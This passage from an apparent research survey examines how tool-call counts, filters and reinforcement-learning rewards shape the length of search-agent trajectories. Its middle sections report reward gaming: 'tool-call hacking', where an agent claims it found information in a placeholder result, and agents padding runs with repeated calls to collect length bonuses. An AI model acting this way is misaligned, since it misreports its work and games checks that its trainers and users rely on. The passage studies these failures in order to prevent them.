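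This example assumes that extra calls are needless, but the studies disagree about that. The shortest correct run is often the luckiest. Suppose a question has five equally plausible candidates and the teacher checks them in random order. Its first choice is right in 20 percent of runs. If the developer draws four runs and keeps the shortest, the first choice is right in 59 percent of the kept runs. The student then sees far fewer examples of recovering from a wrong guess, although it will guess wrong as often as before.

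*WebClipper* offers some support for this concern, since pruning lost most of the gain that training on unpruned runs produced on BrowseComp, where dead ends are common. *SlimSearcher* offers slight evidence against it, because the student trained on economical runs scored 2.2 points higher on BrowseComp than the one trained with standard selection. *WebClipper*'s graph pruning can delete dead ends even from the best run available, whereas *SlimSearcher* chooses among complete runs and keeps any dead ends in the chosen run.

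Changing how the teacher searches can also produce compact training data, without any rule about length. *PrimeSeeker* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recorded the evidence each question required as the question was built. While the teacher worked, software highlighted passages in the search results that matched this evidence, except those that gave away the answer. The highlights were removed before training. The 9,221 trajectories repeated searches and page visits less often than the other data sets examined, and a 30-billion-parameter student trained on them matched or beat agents built for longer searches while making far fewer calls. *PrimeSeeker* did not compare longer and shorter versions of its data, but the result makes it less likely that a capable search agent has to learn from repetitive runs.

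## Audits of how many calls in a long trajectory were needed

Comparing trained student models shows the effect of a whole training set, but not which calls were worth imitating. Several teams have examined recorded runs to see what the calls contributed. Their estimates of the share of wasted calls range from under 10 percent to over 90 percent, mostly because they define waste differently.

### Why failed runs are longer

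The largest collection in these audits is OpenResearcher's 97,000 trajectories. Li and colleagues found that failed runs made nearly twice as many calls on average as successful ones. The median was 79 calls for failed runs and 24 for successful ones.

| Average calls per run | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.1 | 48.8 |
| Open | 13.4 | 19.6 |
| Find | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| All calls | 38.4 | 71.7 |

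Searches account for 80 percent of the difference. Li and colleagues conclude that a failing agent keeps rewording its queries without getting closer to the evidence. The counts fit this explanation, although they don't show how many of the extra searches repeated earlier ones.

Question difficulty could produce the gap in call counts between successful and failed runs even if long searches did not cause failure, because hard questions both lengthen runs and make failure more likely. In an invented example, half the questions are easy and take 20 calls, and half are hard and take 80, whether or not the agent answers correctly. The agent gets 90 percent of the easy questions right and 10 percent of the hard ones. Successful runs then average 26 calls and failed runs 74, although length makes no difference on any single question. OpenResearcher's questions do vary widely in difficulty. Its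 teacher solved some of them almost every time and others never.

Comparing runs on the same question controls for its difficulty. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models the same tools and search engine on BrowseComp-Plus. When the models disagreed on a question, those that answered correctly had made 14 fewer searches on average than those that didn't, so difficulty can't explain the whole gap. But failure also makes runs longer, because an agent usually keeps searching until it finds the answer. Liu, Zhu and colleagues consider this at least as likely as long runs causing failure. The models also differed in skill. GLM 5.1 was the most accurate, at 74.1 percent, with a median of 14 searches, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 38.0 percent with a median of 33.

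Varying how long an agent may search gives better evidence about cause. When Li and colleagues raised the turn limit on BrowseComp-Plus, accuracy rose steadily, then levelled off beyond about 100 turns. *Lost in the Maze* (Yen, Paranjape and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern on BrowseComp with OpenAI's o3. Accuracy was 45.0 percent with a limit of 50 turns, 53.3 percent with 100 and 56.0 percent with 150. A higher limit affects only runs that would otherwise have been cut short, so these results support persistence on unsolved questions, but not extra calls after the agent has found the answer.

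### Seeing the evidence and opening it

Human labels in BrowseComp-Plus identify the documents that contain enough information to derive each answer. Li and colleagues used these labels to check whether the agent had encountered the evidence. The agent answered correctly 61.8 percent of the time when a labeled document appeared in its search results, 86.7 percent when it opened one, and 7.9 percent when it opened none.

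Together, these percentages imply that the evidence appeared in the search results in about 770 of the 830 runs, but that the agent opened it in only about 530. If every page the agent opened had first appeared in its results, it left the evidence unopened in about 240 runs where it was listed, and it answered fewer than one in ten of those questions correctly. Many of these runs needed a closer look at a page already in the results more than they needed another search. Still, an agent is more likely to open the right page if it has worked out what to look for, so making it open more pages would probably help less than the percentages suggest.

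Li and colleagues also varied the tools available to GPT-OSS-120B. With only the search tool, it answered 43.9 percent of the questions correctly and averaged 71 calls. Adding *open* raised accuracy to 56.4 percent and cut the average to 54 calls. Adding *find* as well raised accuracy to 62.2 percent and cut the average to 50 calls. The model and questions were the same, so the longer runs came from missing tools, not greater thoroughness. A minimum-call filter applied to all three sets would favour the least accurate setup.

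### Removable calls in GAIA runs

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, collected 221 runs on GAIA from two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, and had another language model judge each call. The judge marked a call as removable if the agent could have skipped it, or merged it with a neighbouring call, without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer. By this standard, 68.0 percent of all calls were removable, and 82.8 percent of the runs contained at least one such call. That share was similar for the smaller model (85.7 percent) and the larger one (80.2 percent).

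These runs were short. Those with removable calls had an average of 5.7 removable calls, which implies that runs across the whole sample averaged about seven calls, only about two of them necessary. A run with those averages would meet *WebSailor*'s minimum of six calls only because of its removable calls.

However, some removable calls returned useful information. If an agent used two searches to find facts that one better query would have returned, the judge could count one of the two as removable. The share of calls that returned nothing of value is therefore lower than 68 percent.

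Ye and colleagues sorted the problems into three types. The table covers the 183 runs with at least one removable call, and a run can have more than one type of problem.

| Form | Typical behaviour | Share of runs | Wrong answers in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that add nothing | Irrelevant searches, rechecking a settled fact, splitting one lookup into several | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Repeated calls | Nearly the same request and result as before | 63.4% | 68.1% |
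| Unused clues | Side searches after a useful lead has appeared | 41.5% | 73.7% |

Calls that added nothing were the most common form of unneeded call and had the weakest association with failure. In separate tests on GAIA's 165 validation questions, the smaller model got 59.8 percent wrong and the larger one 48.7 percent. If the audited questions were about as hard, runs containing such calls did not fail unusually often.

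Developers usually discard runs with wrong answers before counting calls. At these error rates, a correctness check would remove about two-thirds of the runs with repeated calls and nearly three-quarters of those with unused clues. It would keep most of the runs with calls that added nothing, and those calls could then help a run meet the minimum call count.

In one audited run, only 5 of the 20 calls advanced the task. Six searches returned a link to a table with the relevant figures, but the agent never opened it and reached the call limit without answering. In another run, the agent fetched the right page on its second call but took 15 calls to answer correctly. Seven of the calls in between searched again for the same trial's identifier, and three more tried to read one field from the same data. A correctness check would reject the first run but keep the second, which would also meet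 most published minimum call counts.

The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, was a different model from the two it assessed, though from the same family. In a second round, Ye and colleagues showed it the reference answer and had it label another set of GAIA runs. It marked 61.0 percent of the smaller model's calls as removable. They also compared its labels with a fixed rule that flags a call if an earlier call used the same tool with a nearly identical request and result. The rule flagged 1,307 of 7,964 calls, and the judge had marked 99.8 percent of those as removable.

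The judge can therefore recognise repetition, but these calls made up only 16 percent of the total and were the easiest to assess. The comparison does not test whether the judge can tell a useful check from a pointless one, which would require runs labelled by experts. *SearchAuditor* (2026) notes that the field has lacked even a public set of failed searches in which experts have marked the critical mistakes and their causes.

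The model's behaviour after further training offers some independent support. Ye and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a penalty for each call. On the 37 questions that the smaller model answered correctly in every run both before and after this training, it made 57.5 percent fewer calls afterwards. So more than half its original calls on questions well within its ability seem to have been unnecessary.

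### Failure types in long BrowseComp runs

Yen and colleagues ran o3 on 300 BrowseComp questions in several frameworks and classified its failures. A framework is the software that determines which tools the model has and what enters its context. Their version of ReAct adds the text of every search result to the context, while Search-o1 summarises the results first. Hugging Face's Open Deep Research has one agent delegate searches to another. Yen and colleagues' own framework, SLIM, shows short excerpts, lets the model choose which pages to read, and periodically summarises the history.

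The comparison kept the frameworks at roughly similar cost where possible. Simple rules detected repeated search results, and o3 itself judged most of the other categories, which can overlap.

| | ReAct | Search-o1 | Open Deep Research | SLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn limit | 10 | 50 | 20 | 150 |
| Correct answer | 7.0% | 48.3% | 20.0% | 56.0% |
| Most searches pursued one wrong candidate | 9.3% | 9.3% | 6.7% | 9.7% |
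| Most searches were too unfocused | 44.0% | 33.7% | 58.7% | 34.0% |
| Gave no answer | 1.0% | 4.3% | 32.3% | 27.7% |
| Encountered the answer but did not use it | 0.7% | 26.0% | 1.7% | 30.7% |
| Searches that returned only known pages | 3.9% | 7.2% | 43.9% | 7.6% |
| Unsupported claims, among wrong answers given | 56.7% | 46.8% | 96.2% | 19.0% |

Search-o1 and SLIM had the longest runs and were also the most likely to miss an answer they had encountered, which happened in half of Search-o1's unsuccessful runs and 70 percent of SLIM's. A longer search gives the agent more chances to find the answer but also more text in which to overlook it. However, the judge knew the answer and only had to check whether it appeared in the text, so it may have counted runs in which the agent saw the right name on a page with nothing to connect it to the question.

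SLIM averaged 76 calls per question and Search-o1 averaged 306, partly because Search-o1 fetches every page that a search returns. A developer who pooled runs from both frameworks and set one minimum number of calls would mostly be selecting runs by framework.

### What counts as a wasted call

The audits covered different models and questions, but their definitions alone could produce very different estimates.

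| Audit | What counts as waste | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yen and colleagues, SLIM runs | A search that returns only pages already seen | 7.6% of searches |
| Ye and colleagues | A call that the agent could have skipped or merged | 68.0% of calls |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | A search that leads to no new document labelled as evidence | 77.5–93.6% of searches |

Liu, Zhu and colleagues' definition of waste includes a search that returns ten new but irrelevant pages, while Yen and colleagues' definition does not. Liu, Zhu and colleagues treat each search and any pages the agent opens before the next one as a single unit. They would count the useful dead end in the earlier chess question as waste, because it contains no evidence for the answer.

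Their definition also makes long runs look wasteful almost automatically. BrowseComp-Plus questions average 6.1 evidence documents each, so an agent that makes 33 searches on a typical question can find new evidence in at most about six of them. At least 81 percent of its searches must then count as waste.

The timing of the last new document is more informative. It usually came early, at a median of the third to the ninth search depending on the model. GLM 5.1 then made a median of one more search, while GPT-OSS-120B made 19. GPT-OSS-120B was also the teacher for *OpenResearcher*, whose trajectories may therefore also contain many searches after the last new document. But Liu, Zhu and colleagues used different tools and included failed runs, which a correctness check would discard.

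### Judging a call in hindsight

It only becomes clear after a run ends which search was the last useful one. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that 48 to 64 percent of the unsuccessful runs never found a document containing the answer. The searches at the end of those runs achieved nothing, but it was reasonable to continue because the agent still lacked the answer. They call this "rational continuation under failed retrieval" and suggest that the agent should have changed its queries rather than just stopped sooner.

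Hindsight can greatly inflate the share of calls that an audit marks as removable. On the earlier question with five equally plausible candidates, an agent that checks them in random order until it finds the right one needs three checks on average. An auditor who knows the answer would count one check as necessary and mark the other two, or 67 percent, as removable, even though no agent with the same information could have done better on average. An audit could therefore find a removable share close to Ye and colleagues' 68 percent in runs with no padding.

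Their runs did, however, contain many avoidable repeats. Reinforcement learning cut the smaller model's average from 8.26 calls to 3.42, and the judge classified 58 percent of the removed calls as repeats, so repeats must have made up at least a third of the original calls. Most of these were avoidable without hindsight, apart from cases such as retrying a page that had failed to load.

Much of this repetition probably occurred in runs that a correctness check would reject. Runs that reached the 20-call limit made up 15.6 percent of the smaller model's runs but 38 percent of its calls, and nearly all of these runs ended in a wrong answer. Among correct runs, exploration and checking probably make up a larger share of the removable calls, and judging these calls unnecessary depends most on hindsight.

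One way to reduce the problem is to count only waste that the agent could have recognised in advance. Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured how often an agent followed a query with a nearly identical one. GPT-OSS-120B did this in 5.0 percent of cases and the other models in at most 1.5 percent, once malformed calls were excluded. These rates are far below the share of searches that found no new evidence, though they omit queries that an agent repeated later or reworded. In a fuller audit, the judge could see only the history before each call and assess whether the call was reasonable at that point.

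*The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in reasoning without tools, based on 6,000 attempts by Qwen3-8B at competition mathematics problems. Correct attempts often included an early correction, while wrong ones more often had clusters of revisions near the end. On the 2024 problems, discarding attempts longer than 12,000 words raised accuracy among the rest from 73.2 to 80.6 percent, but a cutoff of 8,000 words lowered it to 71.9 percent. A filter based on clusters of revisions discarded about as many attempts as the 8,000-word cutoff and reached 77.8 percent. Filtering by revision pattern therefore helped mainly where a strict length limit discarded too many correct attempts.

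### Excess searching on easy questions

On easier questions, researchers can test whether a search was necessary by removing it. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had handled correctly and removed its searches one at a time, starting from the last. After each removal, they made the model answer from what remained. They defined the number of searches needed as the smallest number that still produced a correct response.

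Six models averaged 0.620 searches per question, of which 0.364 were needed. About 41 percent of the searches were therefore unnecessary, but that is only about one extra search for every four questions. The models answered many questions without searching.

This method tests each call instead of relying on the judge's opinion, but it also has a hindsight problem. A model may guess correctly before it has any evidence, and the search that confirms the guess then counts as unnecessary. The result also combines two behaviors that *SAAS* (2026) separates: searching for something the model already knows, and continuing to search once the evidence is sufficient. A minimum-call filter could encourage both.

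Extra searching can also make answers worse. Half of the 1,188 test questions, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, had no definite answer. Giving the models a search tool raised their average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined to answer from 54.7 to 47.7 percent. When Xie, Gopinath and colleagues raised the limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 3 searches to 19, its overall accuracy fell from 60.9 to 60.1 percent and the cost per correct response nearly doubled.

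They also argue that no single threshold for excess searching suits every use. One search may be enough for a casual question, but legal research may require an exhaustive search. Developers could run the same removal test on a student before and after training it on filtered trajectories, using questions their users ask, to see whether the filter added unnecessary searches.

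## Reinforcement learning runs in which longer search was rewarded or left unpriced

Filtering can only select from runs that a teacher has already finished. In reinforcement learning, the agent produces new runs after every update, so it can change how it searches in response to what is rewarded. These experiments therefore show the effects of an incentive for length most clearly.

Most of them use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The agent attempts each question several times, and an attempt with reward r_i receives the advantage

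A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts at that question. The update makes every step of an attempt with a positive advantage more likely, and every step of an attempt with a negative advantage less likely. Because the comparison stays within one question, a reward for length favours longer runs over shorter ones that reached the same answer.

### Rewarding completion, economy or both

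In *ASTRA*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same agent under three rewards that treated extra calls differently. The tasks involved general tool use instead of web search. A language model divided each question into sub-tasks with known answers and wrote a small program to serve as the tool for each one, so software could check which sub-tasks the agent had solved. The agent also saw irrelevant tools it had to ignore, and each attempt could last up to 32 turns.

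Suppose a question has n sub-tasks and the agent solves m of them in c calls. Recall, r = m/n, measures completion. Precision, p = m/c, measures economy. Their harmonic mean, F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2pr / (p + r) = 2m / (n + c)

| Run | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 sub-tasks in 4 calls | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 of 4 sub-tasks in 12 calls | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 of 4 sub-tasks in 3 calls | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
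| 1 of 4 sub-tasks in 1 call | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

When recall was the only reward, the eight extra calls in the second run were not penalised, and they might have solved something on another question. The number of turns soon grew rapidly, and the long sequences destabilised training until it collapsed. When precision was the only reward, one safe call scored as well as a complete solution. The number of turns dropped sharply, and training again collapsed, though later. A run with no calls has a precision of zero under this formula, so the reward favoured making very few calls over making none. Only the F1 reward gave stable training.

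The agents trained with F1 improved without taking many more steps. During reinforcement learning, the 14-billion-parameter model's score on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a test of tool use, rose from 48.5 to 58.1 percent, while its average number of steps per sub-task rose from 3.1 to 3.2.

F1 would suit web search less well. Under the formula, solving one more sub-task raises the reward only if it takes fewer than (n + c)/m further calls. If an agent has solved three of four sub-tasks in three calls, solving the last one raises its reward only if it takes at most two more calls. If it takes three, the reward falls from 0.86 to 0.80, even though the agent has now solved all four. That limit is reasonable when every sub-task has a tool that returns the answer. On BrowseComp, finding a single fact may take twenty failed queries, and an agent trained on this reward would learn to give up.

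### How an outcome reward can lengthen runs

Runs can also get longer when the reward ignores length. In *SFR-DeepResearch*, Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues (2025) gave a search agent a reward of 1 for a correct short answer and 0 for a wrong one. In one version of the training, tool calls by an 8-billion-parameter model rose rapidly while its training reward and its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell. The researchers inspected its runs and found it repeating identical calls.

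They trace this to the way the update adds up steps. Every step of an attempt receives the same advantage, so an attempt with 40 steps contributes 40 terms to the loss and an attempt with 5 steps contributes 5. Their correction divides the advantage by the number of steps, T_i:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (std · T_i)

If half the attempts at a question are correct, each step of a correct attempt has an advantage of 1 before the correction. The advantages then add up to 40 over a correct 40-step attempt and 5 over a correct 5-step attempt. Dividing each step's advantage by the number of steps in the attempt makes both totals 1. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with this correction made moderately more calls as training went on, and its score improved.

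This explains why habits from long correct attempts would spread quickly, but Nguyen and colleagues also saw long failed attempts become more common, even with penalties for failure or length. The explanation doesn't account for that, because the update should make the steps of a failed attempt less likely. Repeated calls may also have occurred in long correct attempts and spread from there, but the experiment doesn't test this.

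Before each update, the team also removed attempts that hit a length limit or contained malformed responses, and dropped surplus correct or failed attempts to keep the ratio between the two within a set range. They report that training was unstable and prone to collapse without this filtering, but they show a comparison only for the division by length.

*Fathom-DeepResearch* (Singh, Singh and Moturi, 2025) reports similar growth in a 4-billion-parameter search agent trained on correctness and format. With ordinary GRPO, the agent's responses grew to an average of 9,000 tokens as it made redundant calls. A modified method stops training on questions the agent nearly always answers correctly and, when every attempt at a question fails, replaces one with an earlier success. This shortened responses to 5,000 tokens and raised accuracy on WebWalkerQA from 33.8 to 39.0 percent.

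When Singh and colleagues continued training with the modified method on harder questions, using the same reward, responses stayed at about 5,500 tokens and accuracy reached 43.2 percent. They compared this with a reward that used GPT-4.1 to label each call as new or redundant. A correct attempt lost up to half its value, in proportion to its share of redundant calls. A wrong attempt could earn up to 0.4 for new searches and page visits, always less than a correct one earned. With this reward, responses grew to 14,500 tokens and accuracy rose to 50.0 percent.

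Longer search therefore helped this agent when the reward distinguished new calls from repeated ones. This reward requires a judge to label every call in every attempt. The judge also counts a query on a new but irrelevant subject as new, so an agent can collect the full credit available for a wrong attempt with 8 such searches and 16 such page visits.

### Calls that the answer does not depend on

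A call that returns good evidence may still contribute nothing if the agent ignores the result. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines "tool-call hacking" as earning a high reward through well-formed calls and correct answers when the agent's reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return. This differs from padding, where the extra calls add no evidence. A reward for the number of calls would encourage both, and a minimum-call filter would count both towards its threshold.

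Ma and colleagues describe two signs of the problem, one of which is that the agent settles on a narrow pattern of tool calls whatever the question. They retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools and the usual rewards for format and correctness. In tests, 94.6 percent of the retrained agent's calls went to web search and 3.2 percent to the tool that reads pages. It was less accurate than the original agent, which had fewer tools, on five of seven question sets.

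The other sign is that changing the tool results doesn't change the reasoning. When the researchers replaced the text of a search result with the single word "content", DeepResearcher responded that it had found the information and moved on to the next point. This matches the definition, but the researchers give only one example and no rate. The concentration on web search is weaker evidence, since an agent can rely heavily on one tool and still use what it returns.

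Their remedy makes the agent state after each result whether it helped and which passages it used. During training, they sometimes swap the cited passages for unrelated text and reward the agent if it becomes less likely to call the result helpful. They also reward the agent for citing evidence that supports the answer, and they shift the weight towards correctness as training proceeds.

The resulting agent answered 67.2 percent of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 61.7 percent for the retrained DeepResearcher, and it spread its calls more evenly. Its training began with SFT on GPT-5's runs, filtered to three to ten steps, so the rewards may not account for the whole gain. The rewards also give the agent a reason to make at least one call on easy questions, because a run that answers immediately gets no credit for citations or evidence, even when the model knows the answer.

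### A bonus that depends on the answer

Some developers deliberately reward extra calls because they want an agent that keeps trying when a search fails. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LexiHorizon*, limit the risk by tying the bonus to the answer. A judge grades each answer y at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. With N tool calls, the two main parts of the reward are

R_acc = 0.9y

R_effort = min(0.005N, 0.15) · R_acc

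A wrong answer earns no bonus, however many calls the agent made. A fully correct run gains 0.0045 per call, up to a maximum of 0.135 at thirty calls. A separate penalty subtracts 0.05 for each repetition the software detects, which cancels the bonus for eleven calls. Copying the same query is therefore a poor way to earn the bonus, but a reworded query might escape detection.

The cap limits the size of the bonus but not its influence on training, because GSPO, the variant of GRPO that Nong and colleagues use, divides each attempt's difference from the group's mean reward by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all sixteen attempts at an easy question are fully correct, and half of them make 10 calls while the other half make 30. With no penalties, their rewards are 0.945 and 1.035. The mean is 0.99 and the standard deviation 0.045, so the shorter attempts have an advantage of −1 and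 the longer ones +1. That gap is as large as the one between right and wrong answers in a group that is half correct. On questions the agent has mastered, a small bonus for extra calls can therefore become the whole training signal and reward padding.

The total reward also has a ceiling, whose value the paper doesn't give. With a ceiling of 1, the bonus would stop growing at the twenty-third call, but the advantages in this example would not change.

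The trained 9-billion-parameter agent outscored its base model, with 59.8 percent against 51.1 on xbench-DeepSearch and 38.5 against 36.4 on BrowseComp-ZH. It averaged 54.9 calls per question, far more than the bonus covers. Nong and colleagues did not train a version without the bonus, so its contribution to either result is unknown. They also tested the effect of a rule that keeps only the five latest tool results in the agent's context. Without that rule, the agent averaged 29.5 calls and scored 49.6 percent on xbench-DeepSearch with the same bonus. The space available in the context evidently had a large effect on how long the agent searched.

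### A flat reward over a range of lengths

*SearchArt* instead rewards any length within a broad middle range equally. Its turn reward depends on the number of turns as a share of the maximum. If that maximum is the 100 turns allowed in training, the published settings give these values:

| Turns | Turn reward |
|---|---|
| 2 | −0.96 |
| 5 | −0.75 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.5 |
| 20 to 70 | 1 |
| 75 | 0.5 |
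| 80 | 0 |
| 90 | −0.25 |
| 100 | −1 |

Between 20 and 70 turns, the agent gains nothing by adding or removing a call, so the reward doesn't encourage it to extend a 30-turn search to 60. Past 70 turns, the reward discourages loops. But below 20 turns, it acts much like a minimum-call filter. An agent that answers correctly in 5 turns would gain 1.75 points of turn reward by padding the run to 20.

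The turn reward doesn't depend on correctness, unlike the bonus in LexiHorizon. The paper multiplies it by an unstated weight and adds it to the outcome reward. With any weight above about 0.51, a wrong answer after 20 turns would score higher than a correct answer after 2, assuming equal format rewards. A much smaller weight would prevent this, but it would still favour padding whenever every attempt at an easy question is correct.

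The training questions reduce the danger because runs on the main set of search questions took at least 20 turns, so the penalty for short runs would seldom have applied to an efficient search. The test results also show no sign that the agent stretches every run to 20 turns. On BrowseComp-ZH, its average rose only from 17.2 to 18.5 turns, still below the flat range.

The team nonetheless found that many training attempts overran the context because of repetitive searches that returned little, not because the tools had failed. Some long runs contained useful search, so the researchers added a penalty for redundant calls instead of discarding these attempts. The number of calls then fell sharply early in training before levelling off, which was unexpected for an agent rewarded for longer runs. No version without the turn reward exists for comparison, so the fall could reflect the penalty,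 the upper limit or better searching.

### When the agent stops searching

Rewarding fewer tool calls can fail just as badly. Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with a conventional reward of this kind, as a baseline for their own method. Partway through training, the model collapsed towards making no calls. SlimSearcher's agent also came close to making no calls when its developers removed the requirement that an answer be correct.

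GRPO makes it hard for an agent to resume searching once it has stopped. If an agent sometimes answers correctly from memory, those attempts earn the highest reward because they are correct and incur no tool-call penalty, so the habit of not searching spreads to other questions. Once the agent makes no calls in any attempt at a question, the penalty no longer distinguishes the attempts. If they are also all wrong, they have equal rewards and zero advantage, so nothing in the update would bring searching back.

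A tight context can have a similar effect even without a penalty on calls. When Nong and colleagues halved the context from 128,000 to 64,000 tokens but kept the bonus for calls, many attempts ran out of context before reaching an answer. Later in training, the agent's number of calls and response lengths fell sharply, and its reward dropped almost to zero. The finished agent gave a valid answer in 67 percent of test runs, compared with almost 100 percent for the version with the larger context.

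### A fixed budget for each question

Ye and colleagues propose CARE-PO, which sets the penalty for a tool call according to the question's difficulty. Before training, a language model reduces a successful run to the steps it considers essential. The number of steps becomes the question's budget, B, and the evidence from them becomes a checklist. The researchers check the budget with a second prompt and discard questions whose original run leaves nothing to cut. The budget stays fixed during training, whereas SlimSearcher's reward compares each run with the most efficient correct attempt, so its standard can tighten as the agent's runs get shorter.

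A run's cost is

u = S/B + (1 − Cov)

where S is the number of calls, with each repeated call counted twice, and Cov is the share of the checklist that the agent found. The reward for a correct answer is

R = 1 + 0.5 tanh(γ(1 − u))

where γ sets how steeply the reward falls as the cost rises. With γ = 1, a correct run that finds all the evidence and repeats no call has these rewards:

| Calls | Budget of 4 | Budget of 12 |
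|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 1.16 |
| 12 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Eight calls therefore lower the score more on an easy question than on a hard one. A correct answer scores at least 0.5, and a wrong one scores less, however much evidence the agent gathered.

Two features discourage the agent from abandoning search. First, a correct guess made without any calls finds none of the evidence, so its cost is 1 and its reward is 1.00, the same as for a run that used its entire budget. A short search that finds the evidence earns a higher reward. Second, the researchers add the original successful run to every group of attempts. This run usually scores below average and has no effect, but if most of the agent's attempts fail, it becomes the best example in the group and trains the agent to search again.

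During training, a tag in the prompt sets the effort to low or high, and the penalty for each call depends on that setting. The user can then choose between an agent that makes fewer calls and a more thorough one without training two models. Ye and colleagues tested both settings at 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. On GAIA, five of the six combinations of setting and size were more accurate than the base model and made fewer calls. The sixth matched the base model's accuracy with 58.6 percent fewer calls. The number of calls stayed well above zero throughout training at all three sizes.

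Results on simpler questions that combine several facts were less consistent. The 4- and 27-billion-parameter models kept or improved their accuracy with fewer calls, but the 9-billion-parameter model lost accuracy at both settings. The GAIA results may also overstate the method's benefit, since so many of the base models' calls there could be removed.

The main drawback is the budget. Each question needs a successful run, a checklist and several passes by a language model, and training used only 300 questions. The budget is also set in hindsight, so an agent that sensibly ruled out several candidates before finding the right one could be far over budget. Ye and colleagues respond that an error in the budget changes the strength of the pressure to shorten a search, not its direction. This is true of the formula, but that pressure is still harmful when the search contains no waste.

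Their preparation also includes a minimum-call filter, but for the opposite purpose. They kept only successful runs with at least five calls, because shorter ones left almost nothing to compress. This selected the runs most likely to contain waste, and training then removed the waste.

### What carries over to a single round of fine-tuning

The runaway growth in these experiments depends on the agent training on its own attempts, which doesn't happen in one round of SFT on a fixed teacher's runs. The experiments show the direction in which a length incentive pushes and what the endpoint can look like, but they provide little evidence about how far a student moves in one round. The extra weight that long runs get from summing over steps applies more directly to SFT, since SFT with a summed loss has the same imbalance.

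Many developers follow SFT with reinforcement learning, so a filtered data set may be only the starting point. Singh and colleagues write that reinforcement learning amplifies the habits a model learned in SFT, so the starting trajectories disproportionately influence how it uses tools. They cite work by Gandhi and colleagues on reasoning models but did not test the claim themselves, and they trained their own search model without an SFT stage.

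The step counts in *ASTRA* bear on the question. They are averages per sub-task on BFCL.

| Model | Before training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 32 billion parameters | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

SFT raised one model's average number of calls and lowered another's to the same level, and both averages stayed there during reinforcement learning, even though the F1 reward penalized every call. WebSailor's number of calls was also high after SFT and stayed high. In both cases, reinforcement learning preserved the call counts from SFT without amplifying them, which is still enough to matter to a developer choosing a filter.

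A different reward or task can reverse a model's initial tool-use habits. CARE-PO reduced the number of calls made by models that had been searching too much. In *PRIOR*, the image-tool student that began with the longest runs almost stopped using tools when trained with an outcome reward, because it could answer most questions without them.

An outcome reward alone does little to correct a search agent that has learned to pad. A padded correct run and an efficient correct run both score 1, so they get the same advantage, which is zero if every attempt at the question is correct. Padding would fall only if it led to wrong answers, for instance by filling the context. No published experiment seems to have applied the same reinforcement learning to search agents trained on filtered and unfiltered trajectories, then compared how many tool calls they make on easy questions.

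## Filters that judge the question or the step instead of the length

A minimum-call filter uses length as an easily measured proxy for difficulty. A developer can instead measure difficulty directly, by testing how often a model answers each question correctly, and then judge each run by what its calls contributed. These methods take more work than counting calls, and they also make errors.

### Keeping questions that a model sometimes fails

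The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from Kuaishou's KwaiKAT team, describes a question filter for web search. The team first removed questions that a model could answer without tools. It then tried each remaining question eight times and dropped those with eight correct answers or none. The filter doesn't use length, so padding a run can't get an easy question kept.

If a rule discards questions that the model answers correctly on every attempt, the number of attempts affects which questions it keeps. A model that answers a question correctly 90 percent of the time has a 73 percent chance of getting it right on all three of three attempts, but only a 28 percent chance of doing so on all twelve of twelve. A rule based on three attempts therefore discards many questions that a rule based on twelve would keep.

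Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on coding agents in *SWE-Master*. They made between 3 and 12 attempts at each software issue and found that most issues were solved either every time or never. They then trained one 32-billion-parameter student on correct runs from issues that were solved only some of the time, and another on correct runs chosen at random.

| | Random correct runs | Issues with mixed results |
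|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified tasks solved | 54.2% | 57.8% |
| Average turns | 94.57 | 93.58 |
| Average reasoning tokens | 12,850 | 12,678 |

Both sets contained only correct runs, so neither could include an issue that the teachers never solved. The comparison therefore tests the effect of removing issues they always solved. The gain of 3.6 points is only slightly larger than its standard error, which is about 3.1 points if the two scores are independent. The number of turns barely changed, so if the gain is real, it came from a better choice of tasks and not from longer runs.

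### What a success rate misses

A model can fail a question because the question is faulty. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used language models to audit 2,001 coding tasks and found that 55 percent had tests that could reject a valid solution. About half of these tests checked for behaviour that the task never requested. In the original task pool, the fault affected 74 percent of the tasks that the model never solved and 20 percent of those it sometimes solved. The gap was similar with human labels, at 61 and 21 percent.

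Repairing the tasks supported the diagnosis. After the researchers added the missing requirement, the model solved the repaired tasks in 2.1 more of its eight attempts on average, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. In one task, adding a single sentence raised the number of successful attempts from zero to seven. Passing the tests can also be misleading, since at least 26 percent of the distinct solutions that passed on the cleaned tasks were wrong.

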